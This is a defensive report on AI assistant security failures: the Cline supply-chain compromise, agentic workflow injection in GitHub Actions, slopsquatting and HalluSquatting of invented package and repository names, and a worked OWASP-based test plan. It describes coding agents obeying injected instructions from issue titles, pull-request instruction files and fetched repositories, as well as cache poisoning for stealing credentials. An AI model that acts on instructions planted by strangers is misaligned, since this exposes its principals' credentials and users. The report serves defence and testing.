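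For binding policies, a stricter option is to keep the model from writing the answer at all. The model works out that Moffatt is asking about bereavement fares, and ordinary code displays the paragraph that the airline's lawyers approved. The model can still choose the wrong paragraph, but it can't create a new right to a refund. Customers with unusual circumstances would also get a standard reply, so the program should offer them a person to talk to.

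Fixed text can be wrong too. If Air Canada's chatbot was scripted, an employee had either written the false sentence wrongly or failed to update it. In that case, the remedy would have been to store the policy once and have both the chatbot and the web page display that copy. The policy could still have been wrong, but the airline would not have given a customer two different versions of it.

No company can assemble a report like Deloitte's from approved paragraphs, so expert review remains necessary. Reviewers can miss invented references because they look just like real ones, and a reader who is following the argument has little reason to stop at a footnote. Spot checks are less reliable than they seem. If three of a report's 100 references are invented and a reviewer opens 20 at random, the chance of hitting at least one of the three is only about 49%. A review meant to catch fabrication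 has to cover every reference, and the reviewer should record the passage that supports each claim.

People also make mistakes, even when they check carefully. Moffatt calculated the difference between the fares as $880.36, which the tribunal wrongly corrected to $870.36. The two tickets cost $1,640.36, $10 more than the total in the decision. The tribunal made another $10 error in working out the reduced fare, so its award was $20 lower than its own figures support. A spreadsheet would have caught both errors. Companies can use software to check sums, quotations and whether a reference exists, so that experts can spend their time judging whether the reference supports the claim.

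## Cline: a prompt injection that became a supply-chain compromise

A prompt injection appears to have led to a supply-chain compromise of Cline, an open-source agent that helps programmers write code. The attackers in the earlier cases each relied mainly on one kind of failure. Programmers run Cline either as a code editor extension, which has about five million installations, or as a command-line program from npm. On 17 February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of the command-line program, cline@2.3.0, which also installed another agent, OpenClaw, on the user's machine.

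### From a bug report to the publishing credentials

Anyone with a GitHub account can report a bug in Cline by opening an "issue" on the project's public page. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an automated job to sort these reports. For each new issue, the job started Anthropic's Claude with the issue's title in its prompt and let it run commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan explains that an instruction in the title could make Claude run a stranger's code. He tried this on his own copy of the project, and Claude followed the instruction every time. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, compares this setup to giving every GitHub user command access to the machine that ran the job.

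By itself, this indirect prompt injection would have given an attacker little. The job could read Cline's source code and edit issues but couldn't change the code, and the only secret it held directly was a key for Anthropic's service. An assessor who examined only this job's permissions might have rated the finding moderate.

The next trust boundary separated the sorting job from the job that published a test version of Cline every night. GitHub gives each project a cache, where jobs store downloaded packages for reuse. Any job on the project's main branch can write to this cache, even if its developers never set it up to do so. Code running in the sorting job could therefore push out the genuine packages and put tampered ones in their place. After GitHub changed the way it clears full caches in November 2025, this could be done in minutes. When the nightly job loaded the tampered packages,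 their code would run with access to the credentials for publishing Cline on npm and in two extension stores.

The credentials for Cline's nightly test releases could also publish real ones. The extension stores tie a credential to a publisher and npm ties it to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release. Cline's real release job didn't use the cache and needed a maintainer's approval, but a thief with the nightly credentials could publish without running that job.

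### The report, the fix and the wrong token

Khan reported the problem on 1 January, through GitHub's private channel and by email. He wrote twice more and messaged Cline's chief executive, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting job within 30 minutes, and the same day it stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache.

Cline also tried to replace its credentials, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. According to Rizwan, staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. Cline had another chance to notice the mistake on 10 February, when an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working Cline credentials and Khan passed the message on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token.

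Somebody used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline at 11:26 UTC on 17 February. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that StepSecurity, which monitors package registries, flagged the release 14 minutes later. Cline published a clean version at 19:23 and marked the unauthorised one as deprecated at 19:30, about eight hours after its release. By then it had been downloaded roughly 4,000 times. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports 418,545 downloads of Cline in the preceding 30 days, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. Most people who downloaded Cline during those hours therefore probably got the unauthorised version, which is plausible because developers tend to install Cline by name without choosing a version.

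The damage seems to have been slight. The official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline's own program was unchanged. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install on someone's machine because it can run commands and keeps a service running in the background, but Plate points out that the unauthorised release neither installed nor started that service. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) quotes Microsoft as seeing a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Whoever published the unauthorised release could have used the same token to deliver a password stealer like the one in LiteLLM.

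### How the token was stolen

The evidence is strong for the first and last steps of the attack and weaker for the steps between them. Khan's tests showed that a stranger could inject instructions into the sorting job, and Cline agrees. npm's records show that the unauthorised release came from Cline's npm account and bypassed the project's build process.

Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title contained an instruction much like the ones Khan had tested (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). Khan hadn't published anything yet, but his test copy of Cline was public, and Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the instruction there. Khan says he never ran his tests on Cline's own project, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's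 nightly jobs failed in an unusual way. Khan recognised the failures as a trace of a tool he had released to demonstrate cache attacks.

Whoever opened the January issue most likely got into the sorting job, tampered with the cache and took the credentials from the nightly job. But nobody has published a record of the credentials being taken. Khan calls the sorting job the most obvious way in but isn't sure of it, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the credentials were stolen. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done at each step but does not say that anyone did it.

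It is even less certain who published the release, and it may not have been the thief. Bargury's article attributes both the theft and the release, with high confidence, to the account that opened the January issue. But his working notes, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), give low confidence to the claim that this account published the release, because there was no direct evidence. The GitHub archive was unlikely to contain any, because it records public activity on GitHub and the release was uploaded to npm under Cline's own name.

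Cline removed the sorting job on the day of Khan's disclosure, so Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) can't be quite right that an unknown actor exploited "the same flaw" eight days later. To publish, the actor needed only a token that someone had stolen earlier and that still worked.

### One event, two findings

Suppose one of the wholesaler's developers installed Cline on the afternoon of 17 February. The wholesaler's assessor should record a supply-chain compromise, because someone tampered with the package before the wholesaler received it. Cline's assessor should record a prompt injection as the probable point of entry, and the stolen credentials and unauthorised release as its results.

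Both findings are correct, and neither organisation could act on the other's. The maintainers of Cline's build system can take tools away from the sorting agent, but the wholesaler has no control over that. Its own IT administrators can remove OpenClaw and control which versions developers install. Testing the wholesaler's assistant for prompt injection would have found nothing relevant, because the injection happened in another organisation's system about three weeks before the package arrived.

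The tampering with packages in the cache is better treated as part of the intrusion than as a supply-chain compromise of Cline. The cache belonged to Cline's own project, and the packages were most likely genuine when Cline received them and altered afterwards. If the thief turns out to have entered by some other route, Cline's assessor will have to change the main label, but the wholesaler's assessor will not.

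The severity also depends on whether the finding is assessed for the people who installed the package or for Cline. Bargury objects to the official rating of low and thinks the incident is as serious as any. The advisory covers people who installed the package, and the harm to them was small. For Cline, a low rating would badly understate the severity, because the company had lost control of credentials that could have been used to send malicious code to millions of editors.

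The advisory mentions a compromised token but no language model, and its weakness-type field is empty, so a count based on the advisory would miss the prompt injection. The AI Incident Database's entry on the same event begins with the prompt injection. It lists Cline as a deployer of the AI system and also, along with Cline's users, as a harmed party.

### Which fix would have broken the chain

Khan proposed the first three fixes in this table. Cline adopted similar or stricter versions of the first two and now publishes to npm only with short-lived credentials. Rizwan's list of completed changes doesn't include separate credentials for test releases.

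| Link in the chain | Fix | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text makes the agent run commands | Let the agent read files and answer issues, with no command tool | Misleading labels and replies; another way into the build system |
| The sorting job alters packages that the release job loads | No shared cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials | Theft of whatever the sorting job itself can reach |
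| Test credentials can publish real releases | A separate publisher and package for test versions | A malicious test version |
| A stolen token keeps working | Short-lived credentials, with publishing by token switched off | An intruder who publishes while the release job is running |
| Users install the newest version immediately | Exact version pins, or a waiting period | The same release reaches everyone who does neither |

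Removing the command tool would have prevented the attack chain that Khan described, but it would have made no difference if the thief came in some other way. Keeping the cache out of the release jobs would have stopped an intruder who came in through any low-privilege job, but only if the cache was the route to the credentials. The strange failures in the nightly jobs suggest that the thief did use the cache.

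The use of an old npm token is the only step in the attack that doesn't have to be inferred. Deleting the right token on 9 February, or using an npm setting that refuses tokens, would have stopped cline@2.3.0 however the thief had obtained the token. Likhith reports that Cline published earlier releases through Trusted Publishing, which uses short-lived credentials and which LiteLLM adopted after its own compromise. But Plate found that Cline hadn't turned off publishing with tokens, so the stolen one still worked. Cline now tests whether an old credential has stopped working instead of relying on a management page.

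Proper revocation would have been the surest way to prevent this particular release, but a poor choice as the only fix in December. Before 9 February the thief could have used the token at any time, and could also have sent malicious code to the much larger number of people who use the editor extension. Short-lived npm credentials wouldn't have protected the extension stores either. If Cline could have made only one change at the start, removing the command tool would have been best, because sorting bug reports doesn't require running commands and every later step in the likely chain depended on that tool.

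Users could have protected themselves without waiting for Cline. StepSecurity's tool for delaying new packages waits two days by default, which would have blocked the unauthorised version because Cline replaced it within eight hours. Pinning an earlier version would also have worked, although people often don't pin a program they install by hand. Plate suggests checking whether a new version lacks the build provenance that earlier ones had, as this one did. He adds that nobody can do this by hand for the hundreds of indirect dependencies in a typical project, so package managers would have to refuse such versions automatically.

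### Other agents in build systems

Cline's arrangement was not unusual. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of GitHub in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files (which define automated jobs) referring to the Claude tool Cline had used. About 2,200 more referred to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 to Google's.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 13,392 workflows that use AI add-ons. Their program traces text that a stranger can write, such as an issue's title, to see whether it reaches an agent's prompt or influences a later step. It flagged 519 possible vulnerabilities, and the researchers confirmed 496 as exploitable under their assumptions about the attacker. Of these, 343 were previously unknown. They also examined 1,033 of the add-ons, only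 21 of which offered an explicit way to restrict who could trigger them.

Some of these workflows would remain vulnerable even if the agent had no tools. In an example adapted from OpenAI's Codex project, an agent reads an issue and suggests labels, which an ordinary script then applies. A stranger who writes an issue can therefore influence what the script does. Wrong labels do little harm, but a script that used the agent's answer to decide what to publish could do more. Removing an agent's tools protects the workflow only if later steps also treat its answer as untrusted.

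Isbarov and colleagues tested eleven attack scenarios on agents from four providers, using real workflows in temporary GitHub projects. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one high-severity scenario. The most consequential weakness involved the file where a project's maintainers keep standing instructions for their agent. An outsider who proposes a code change can include a new version of that file, and the agent reviewing the change may load it as if the maintainers had written it. The outsider's text then has more authority than an issue title, and models trained to treat text in bug reports as untrusted may still follow it.

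The researchers also compared their live results with simulated tests. Of 69 attack methods, 14 worked on GitHub. AgentDojo predicted only four of the 14, and two other simulators predicted none. In one case, GitHub's software had left a credential in a file on the real machine, but the simulated machine had no such file. Isbarov and colleagues don't fault the simulators, which weren't designed for build systems. But a good AgentDojo score is weak evidence that an agent sorting a company's bug reports is secure.

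An assessor should therefore test a copy of the real build system by placing harmless instructions in issues, proposed changes and the agent's own instruction file. The copy should use dummy credentials with no access, and the test should cover every job that shares its cache. The copy should also be private, given how the attacker seems to have found Khan's. The assessor should then list what the agent could reach in each job, including anything a later job would load. Attackers have begun to automate the same search. Less than two weeks after the Cline release, *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) described an autonomous bot that had spent a week attacking the build systems of major open-source projects and had stolen a token with write access from one of the most popular projects on GitHub.

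## Invented package names: a hallucination an attacker can use

Publishing the unauthorised version of Cline required a stolen token, but an attacker can exploit an invented package name without stealing anything. When a coding model recommends a package that doesn't exist, anyone can register the name on npm or PyPI, and a developer who follows the model's advice will then install whatever the new owner has put there. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

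Registering a package name that a model invented resembles typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package and waits for someone to mistype the real name. npm blocks new names that are too similar to existing ones, but Durnas points out in *What is Slopsquatting?* that this doesn't help when an invented name resembles nothing on the registry. The developer makes no typing error and, unlike in the LiteLLM attack, nobody tampers with a genuine package.

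### How react-codeshift reached 237 repositories

On 17 October 2025, somebody added 47 machine-written "skills" to a public GitHub repository. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. At least two of the 47 contained instructions to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. Its name blends those of react-codemod and jscodeshift, two real tools that automatically rewrite old code.

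Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that other people then copied the repository, and about 100 of the copies kept the file in the same place. One user put it into more than 30 repositories of their own, and someone translated it into Japanese. By 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name himself, 237 repositories contained it. All of them came from one hallucination that people had copied, not from 237 models making the same mistake.

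The skills used npx, a command that downloads a package from npm if the computer doesn't have it and then runs it. It prompts for confirmation first, but Eriksen expects agents and most people to say yes. His package, an empty placeholder, had about 74 downloads on the first day and 12 over the next five days. He attributes the first day's downloads to mirrors and security scanners, which fetch every new package. The count then drops to zero for a name nobody uses, so he concludes the other 12 came from agents following the skills. That is plausible, although download counts don't show whether an agent or a person ran the command.

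### What models invented in 2024

Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security had shown two years earlier that an invented name could attract downloads. He asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noticed that they kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, which didn't exist. In January 2024 he published a harmless package under that name. Willison (2024) reported that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Durnas adds that Alibaba had copied the install command into the public instructions for one of its projects.

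Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured the problem on a much larger scale in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. They took package names from any install commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which the original task needed. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registries' lists of 10 January 2024.

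The 16 models recommended packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those recommendations (19.7%) were for packages that didn't exist, with 205,474 distinct names among them. The overall rate depends heavily on the choice of models, because 13 of the 16 were open models, which anyone can download. On average, 21.7% of the open models' recommendations were for nonexistent packages, compared with 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

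### Why recurrence matters more than the average

Suppose 1,000 developers ask a model the same question, and it invents a package name in 50 of its answers, a rate of 5%. If it invents a different name each time, an attacker who registers one of them reaches at most one developer, and only by guessing the name in advance. If it invents the same name all 50 times, the rate is still 5%, but a single registration reaches all 50 developers.

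Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The invented name reappeared in all ten answers for 43% of the prompts and in no answers for 39%. An attacker can run the same experiment, because the models that developers use are open to everyone, as *Importing Phantoms* (2025) points out. The attacker would then register only the names that recur. Removing only the one-off names would therefore lower the average hallucination rate but leave the attacker with almost as many opportunities.

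Invented names commonly recur, partly because models tend to guess when they lack the answer, and package naming conventions make some guesses much more likely than others. The invented name was often the model's most probable answer. When Spracklen and colleagues changed the settings to restrict models to their most probable tokens, the rate of invented names rose slightly.

### Current models and the figure of 127

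Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated Spracklen and colleagues' experiment on five newer models in April 2026. He used the same prompts and collected 199,840 answers.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
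| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini is worst on one measure and best on the other largely because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, is no longer far behind the commercial ones. The best rate has hardly changed since 2024, but the two studies are only roughly comparable. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list packages. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low. Churilov tested plain answers, without the search tools an agent might use.

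The five models had 104 invented names in common. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. An attacker who registered a few of them could reach users of four companies' models at once. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials and forum posts, in which people often refer to a package by an informal name. Python code that uses pillow, for example, imports it as PIL.

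Many accounts give a different figure, 127 shared names, of which an attacker could still register 53. Both numbers come from earlier versions of Churilov's paper, and Churilov (2026) repeated them in the abstract of a talk in October. In *Dependency Steering Attacks and Slopsquatting*, Vaughan presents the 127 and the results from 2024 as if they came from one experiment. In November, Churilov checked every name against the live registries and replaced the 127 with 104. The earlier versions had relied on old package lists and had counted some correct import statements as invented names. PyPI and the security company Socket had arrived at the 53 by reviewing the 127 names and finding 41 that could still be registered on PyPI and 12 on npm. The 12 are still in the list of 104, but Churilov hasn't re-estimated the total that could be registered because PyPI didn't identify its 41.

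The rate of invented package names also depends on what people ask. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a developer's own computer. The rate was between 0 and 10% for routine requests and between 40 and 73% for prompts they wrote to provoke invented names.

### HalluSquatting: repositories and skills

Callahan (2026), in *HalluSquatting Turns AI Hallucinations Into a Deterministic Supply Chain Attack*, gives 85% as the consistency with which coding assistants invent package names. But the figure comes from research on a related attack. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), who named that attack, tested GitHub repositories and agent skills, not packages, in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*.

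A GitHub address contains the owner's name as well as the project's. People usually remember only the project, so when they ask an assistant to download it, the model has to supply the owner. Spira and colleagues asked six models for commands to download ten popular projects from 2025 and five older ones, 100 times each. The models got the owner wrong in 92.4% of answers about the recent projects and 0.9% of those about the older ones, which were presumably in their training data. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the invented owner's name was available for anyone to register.

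The researchers registered one such name and put a harmless copy of the real project there. They then added hostile instructions to the downloaded files on their own test machine. Six coding assistants fetched the false repository and carried out the instructions in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant and the instructions. The hallucination had led the assistant to a stranger's text, which contained an indirect prompt injection. An attacker wouldn't need to email the victim or know who the victim was.

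Skills were an even easier target. When the researchers asked OpenClaw to install 14 skills, ten times each, it chose an unregistered name in 127 of the 140 trials.

In one set of tests, the assistant found the right repository 93.4% of the time when it had searched the web first and 0.9% of the time when it hadn't. The models chose when to search, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but a gap that large is a strong reason to require a search. Searching won't always be enough, because two projects can share a name and an attacker can write a description that ranks well in search results.

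Most of the companies that replied didn't accept the problem as a security flaw of their own. GitHub attributed it to the models and the agents. Anthropic and OpenAI said their bug-bounty programmes, which pay for reports of security flaws, don't cover this kind of model output. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, called it a supply-chain risk and said it was considering reserving the most likely wrong names.

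### Malicious use and demonstrations

Lanyado, Eriksen, and Spira and colleagues ran demonstrations. Criminals have published malware under names a model might invent, but it is hard to prove that they got the names from a model.

| Case | What researchers have established | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| PhantomRaven, 2025 | 126 npm packages that stole developers' credentials, with over 86,000 downloads | That the attacker chose the names because models invent them |
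| Flooding Dropper, August 2026 | 846 malicious components on npm | The same; some of the names may be random |
| One npm name in Churilov's study | Models invented the name, and malware appeared under it afterwards | That the attacker knew of the invention, or that anyone installed the package |
| A false postal marketplace | Several models gave a non-existent web address, which attackers registered 23 days later for phishing | That the attackers found the address through a model |

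Koi Security, which discovered PhantomRaven, says victims installed the packages on the advice of AI assistants, but its only evidence is the packages' names. One was unused-imports, and the real package is called eslint-plugin-unused-imports. A person could easily make the same mistake, because configuration files for ESLint, the tool that the package extends, use the short form. Other names on Koi's list, such as pensions-portals-fe, look more like companies' internal packages, which attackers imitate in a different kind of attack. Durnas, who thinks slopsquatting is probably happening, concedes that nobody can prove what the attackers intended.

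The evidence for the August campaign is equally weak. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher who thought the names were either slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes an operation that generated npm accounts and published a few packages from each, which suggests that the attackers cared more about volume than about specific names.

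The order of events is clearer in the postal case, which Kumari describes in *What is AI squatting?*, drawing on research by the security company Palo Alto Networks. That case involved a website rather than a package, but the method would be the same.

Churilov also has some evidence of how keen attackers are to register such names, because he mistakenly published his list of shared names on 30 April 2026 and didn't fully remove it until November. By then, somebody had registered one of the 104 names on the current list and 24 of the 2,178 names he had never published. Both shares are about 1%, so publication had no visible effect, although with so few names he could have detected only a large effect. Some of the people who registered names may have been researchers or defenders. The models also recommended at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before his tests, although the registries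 had already removed the malware.

### Checking the name

Confirming that a package exists before installing it, as is usually advised, does not protect against an invented name that someone has since registered. For react-codeshift, the check would have worked until 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name, and it would have failed in the same way if an attacker had registered it instead. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four wrong names that Raj and Sahu give as examples and found all of them on PyPI. One was tabula, a table formatter last updated in 2012. The correct name for the package that extracts tables from PDF files is tabula-py, but a model may recommend tabula for that task. Schipper reports that half of the invented names Raj and Sahu's system flagged already existed on PyPI.

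The check also raises false alarms. Four of Churilov's 104 names are correct in code for Ember, a JavaScript framework, although npm has no separate packages under those names. Schipper went through a month of his own agents' install commands, and the only name missing from the registries was a program he had written but never published.

Checking a package's age and publisher is better than checking only that it exists. Durnas recommends finding out who registered a package and when, and whether that fits the real maintainer. Download counts are a poor guide, since unused-imports still had 233 downloads a week in February 2026. Raj and Sahu automate part of the checking with a classifier that uses ten features of a package's name and registry record. The classifier caught the registered lookalikes that the existence check had missed, but an attacker writes much of the registry record and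 can make it more convincing.

A three-day delay would have stopped both malicious LiteLLM releases, but it helps much less against slopsquatting. Thousands of people install a popular package within hours, so somebody soon notices if it is malicious. A slopsquatter can publish a package and wait for months. The PhantomRaven campaign began in August 2025, and 80 of its packages were still active when Koi found it in October. A company would need a minimum age of several months for any package it hadn't used before, with exceptions for new ones that a person has examined.

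### Controlling the installation

With an approved package list, developers and agents can install only what somebody at the company has already accepted, and an attacker can't get onto the list by registering a name. Spracklen and colleagues consider such lists blunt, and the lists need constant updating, which could be a lot of work. Bloom Security estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). But many installations are repeats. The 121 install commands that Schipper's agents proposed in August contained only 34 different names, so a reviewer would have had 34 decisions to make that month and probably fewer the next.

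How the company enforces the list matters as much as what is on it. Vaughan offers a short script that makes OpenAI's Codex refuse unapproved packages, but it looks only for the commands "pip install" and "npm install". It would have missed the react-codeshift skills, which used npx. A company can avoid this gap by making its machines fetch every package from an internal registry that holds only approved ones, whichever command the agent uses.

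Isolation limits the damage from a package that gets through. By default, Codex has no network access while it works on a developer's machine, so it can't download an invented package. In the cloud version, a setup phase installs a fixed set of packages, and the agent then works offline without the company's secrets. Allowing connections only to npm and PyPI doesn't keep the attacker's package out, because the package is on one of those registries. Blocking the scripts that packages run during installation wouldn't have stopped the August malware, which ran when a developer's program loaded it. Isolation also ends when a developer moves the agent's code, along with the package, into a product.

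Registries can protect people who do none of this. PyPI's list of prohibited names and its rules on spelling variants had already blocked 68 of the 109 PyPI names on Churilov's earlier list. Registries could efficiently reserve the most common invented names, since 104 names account for 42% of the mentions. They can't realistically reserve every one, because five models produced 2,282 names from a single set of prompts. They can also be slow to remove malicious packages. When researchers reported a later wave of PhantomRaven, 81 of its 88 packages were still on npm, according to VPN Central's *New PhantomRaven npm wave uses 88 malicious packages to steal developer secrets*.

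### Why a company needs both

Model developers can make invented package names rarer. Spracklen and colleagues retrained one of the DeepSeek models on answers that contained only real packages, and its rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 2.7%. Its score on a standard programming test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. Adding the names of relevant real packages to the prompt required no retraining but lowered the rate only to 12.2%. These were small models from 2024, so the loss in programming performance may be smaller now. A newer training method uses the registry to decide which names are real, but its developers acknowledge that it treats an invented name as correct if an attacker has registered it.

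A much better model wouldn't have removed react-codeshift from the 237 repositories that already contained it. Agents that loaded those skills were following written instructions and didn't have to invent a package name, so only a control on installation would have stopped them.

However, controls on installation work poorly if models often invent package names. Each blocked package interrupts a task while somebody decides whether the model was wrong or the list of approved packages is out of date. If 5% of a developer's 350 monthly installations used invented names, the developer would face about 17 interruptions a month. At 0.5%, there would be fewer than two, and the developer would be less likely to start approving everything.

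An assessor can test the model and the installation controls separately. To test the model, the assessor asks it each of the developers' typical questions ten times and records which unapproved package names recur. To test the controls, the assessor publishes a harmless package under a made-up name in a private test registry, leaves it off the approved list and names it in one of the agent's skill files. The agent should fail to install the package whether the skill uses pip, npm or npx.

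## One assistant tested for all three failures

Suppose the wholesaler from the opening example hires assessors to test its assistant for all three failures. Nothing yet checks outgoing account numbers against the ledger. The assessors work on a copy of the system with the same model, instructions, tools and mailbox contents, and its outgoing emails go to an address they control. The wholesaler's test results below are illustrative.

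### OWASP's testing guides

OWASP's Top 10 lists risks but doesn't explain how to test a system for them. In November 2025, OWASP published version 1 of a separate AI Testing Guide, with tests in four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data (OWASP, 2025). The guide's stated aim is trustworthiness, of which security is only a part, so an assessor can test for hallucination without first deciding whether it is a security problem.

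Four of the tests match the wholesaler's three failures. AITG-APP-01 and AITG-APP-02 cover direct and indirect prompt injection, AITG-APP-11 covers hallucinations and AITG-INF-01 covers supply-chain tampering. (The file list in OWASP's repository has 32 tests. mastepanoski, in *owasp-ai-testing*, a restatement of the guide written for AI agents, gives the total as 44, but the tests it lists also add up to 32.)

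Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* puts hallucination in the model layer, whereas OWASP lists it under application tests. OWASP's classification suits the wholesaler, which can't retrain its supplier's model but can improve the search and check what the assistant sends.

The tests need adapting to the system. For hallucination, mastepanoski suggests asking about obscure but verifiable facts, and requesting citations and checking whether they exist. An assistant that answers questions about invoices could do badly on both tests and still give every customer the right account number.

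OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) explains why the results of simulated attacks on generative AI are harder to interpret than those of ordinary security tests. A tester who tries to steal an administrator's password either gets it or doesn't, but when a model is right a little over 90% of the time, its normal errors are hard to distinguish from damage done by an attacker. The guide therefore recommends statistical thresholds and continuous monitoring. OWASP has since added a longer manual, which the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Resources Library* describes as an eight-phase method that includes planning, reconnaissance, exploitation and impact assessment.

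### The plan and the pass criteria

The assessors agree the pass criteria with the wholesaler before they start, because they might be tempted to choose a lenient threshold after seeing the results. They could take some criteria from another OWASP document, the AI Security Verification Standard. According to LRQA's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the standard has twelve chapters of requirements, including one on the model supply chain. A starter kit from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, also has testers set thresholds before testing, and it includes separate tests for hallucination and for adversarial prompts.

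| | Prompt injection | Supply-chain compromise | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan | 30 hostile emails, ten runs each | Compare 214 components with the approved list; offer the build a harmless, unapproved update | 400 questions sampled from last year's customer emails |
| Evidence | Planted email, search results, reply, tool calls, message sent | Versions, hashes, build records, date of the check | Question, search results, reply, document that settles the answer |
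| Pass criterion | No test account number in any outgoing message | Every component matches and the build refuses the update | At most five wrong replies, none with a wrong account number |
| Owner of the fix | The assistant's developers | IT operations | Developers for the search; accounts department for the documents |
| Retest after | A new model, tool, set of instructions or source of outside text | Every release and any change to the build | A new model or a change to the search or documents |

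In the injection test, each planted email tells the assistant to give customers an account number that the assessors made up. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to confirm that the search returns the planted text before testing whether the model acts on it. The assessors therefore count an attempt only if the planted email reached the model. They include adaptive attacks, in which they rewrite emails that fail. They run out of time before testing attachments, and they record this gap as a finding.

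The assessors also send requests straight to the email tool, bypassing the model, as the Exchange recommends. The tool sends any account number it receives. The wholesaler had put a rule against unlisted accounts in the model's instructions, but no software enforced it. The assessors would report the missing check even if every injection failed.

The supply-chain test uses the package checks described for LiteLLM. To test for hallucination, the assessors compare each reply with the company's documents. To decide which errors matter most, AppSec Labs, a testing firm, asks whether anyone makes a consequential decision based on an answer that nothing verifies. A customer who pays into an account named by the assistant is making such a decision.

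The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *AI Red Teaming* recommends assigning clear ownership of each system's risk. The wholesaler needs more than one owner for wrong replies, because the developers can't correct an outdated returns policy and the accounts department can't repair a faulty search. The assessors use the saved search results to decide who should handle each error.

The retest conditions broadly follow Srivastava, who recommends testing again whenever the model or its instructions change, and about every quarter even if nothing has changed. After a fix, testers should repeat the original attack and then try related ones, in case the developers blocked only one wording.

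### No success in 300 injection attempts

None of the 300 attempts gets the made-up account number into an outgoing message. This doesn't mean that the success rate is zero. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^300. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

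The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1% per attempt. If it were any higher, a clean run of 300 would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing three by the number of clean attempts gives approximately this upper bound, so the assessors would need about 3,000 clean attempts to lower it to 0.1%.

Even a 1% success rate would give an attacker about a 14% chance of at least one success over fifteen independent attempts. The test doesn't show that the risk is this high, but it doesn't rule it out.

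The calculation also assumes that the ten runs of each email are independent. If the wording alone determines whether an email works, repeating it adds no information, and the assessors have effectively tested only 30 attacks. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. The right bound is probably between this figure and the one that assumes independence, since models vary from run to run. With a fixed number of attempts, testing more wordings with fewer repeats would usually reveal more.

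Even the 9.5% applies only to attacks like the 30 the assessors tried, all of which were text in the body of an email. It provides little evidence about instructions in an attachment or spread over several messages. OWASP AI Exchange warns that a model can resist an attack in a single message and still fail to resist one over a long conversation.

The injection test result meets its criterion, but it is a weak pass because the email tool will send any number. All the protection came from the model, which the supplier can replace with a new version at any time.

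### Twenty wrong answers in 400

The assistant answers 20 of the 400 customer questions wrongly, or 5%. A different sample would probably have given a slightly different figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where *r* is the observed rate, *n* the number of answers, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

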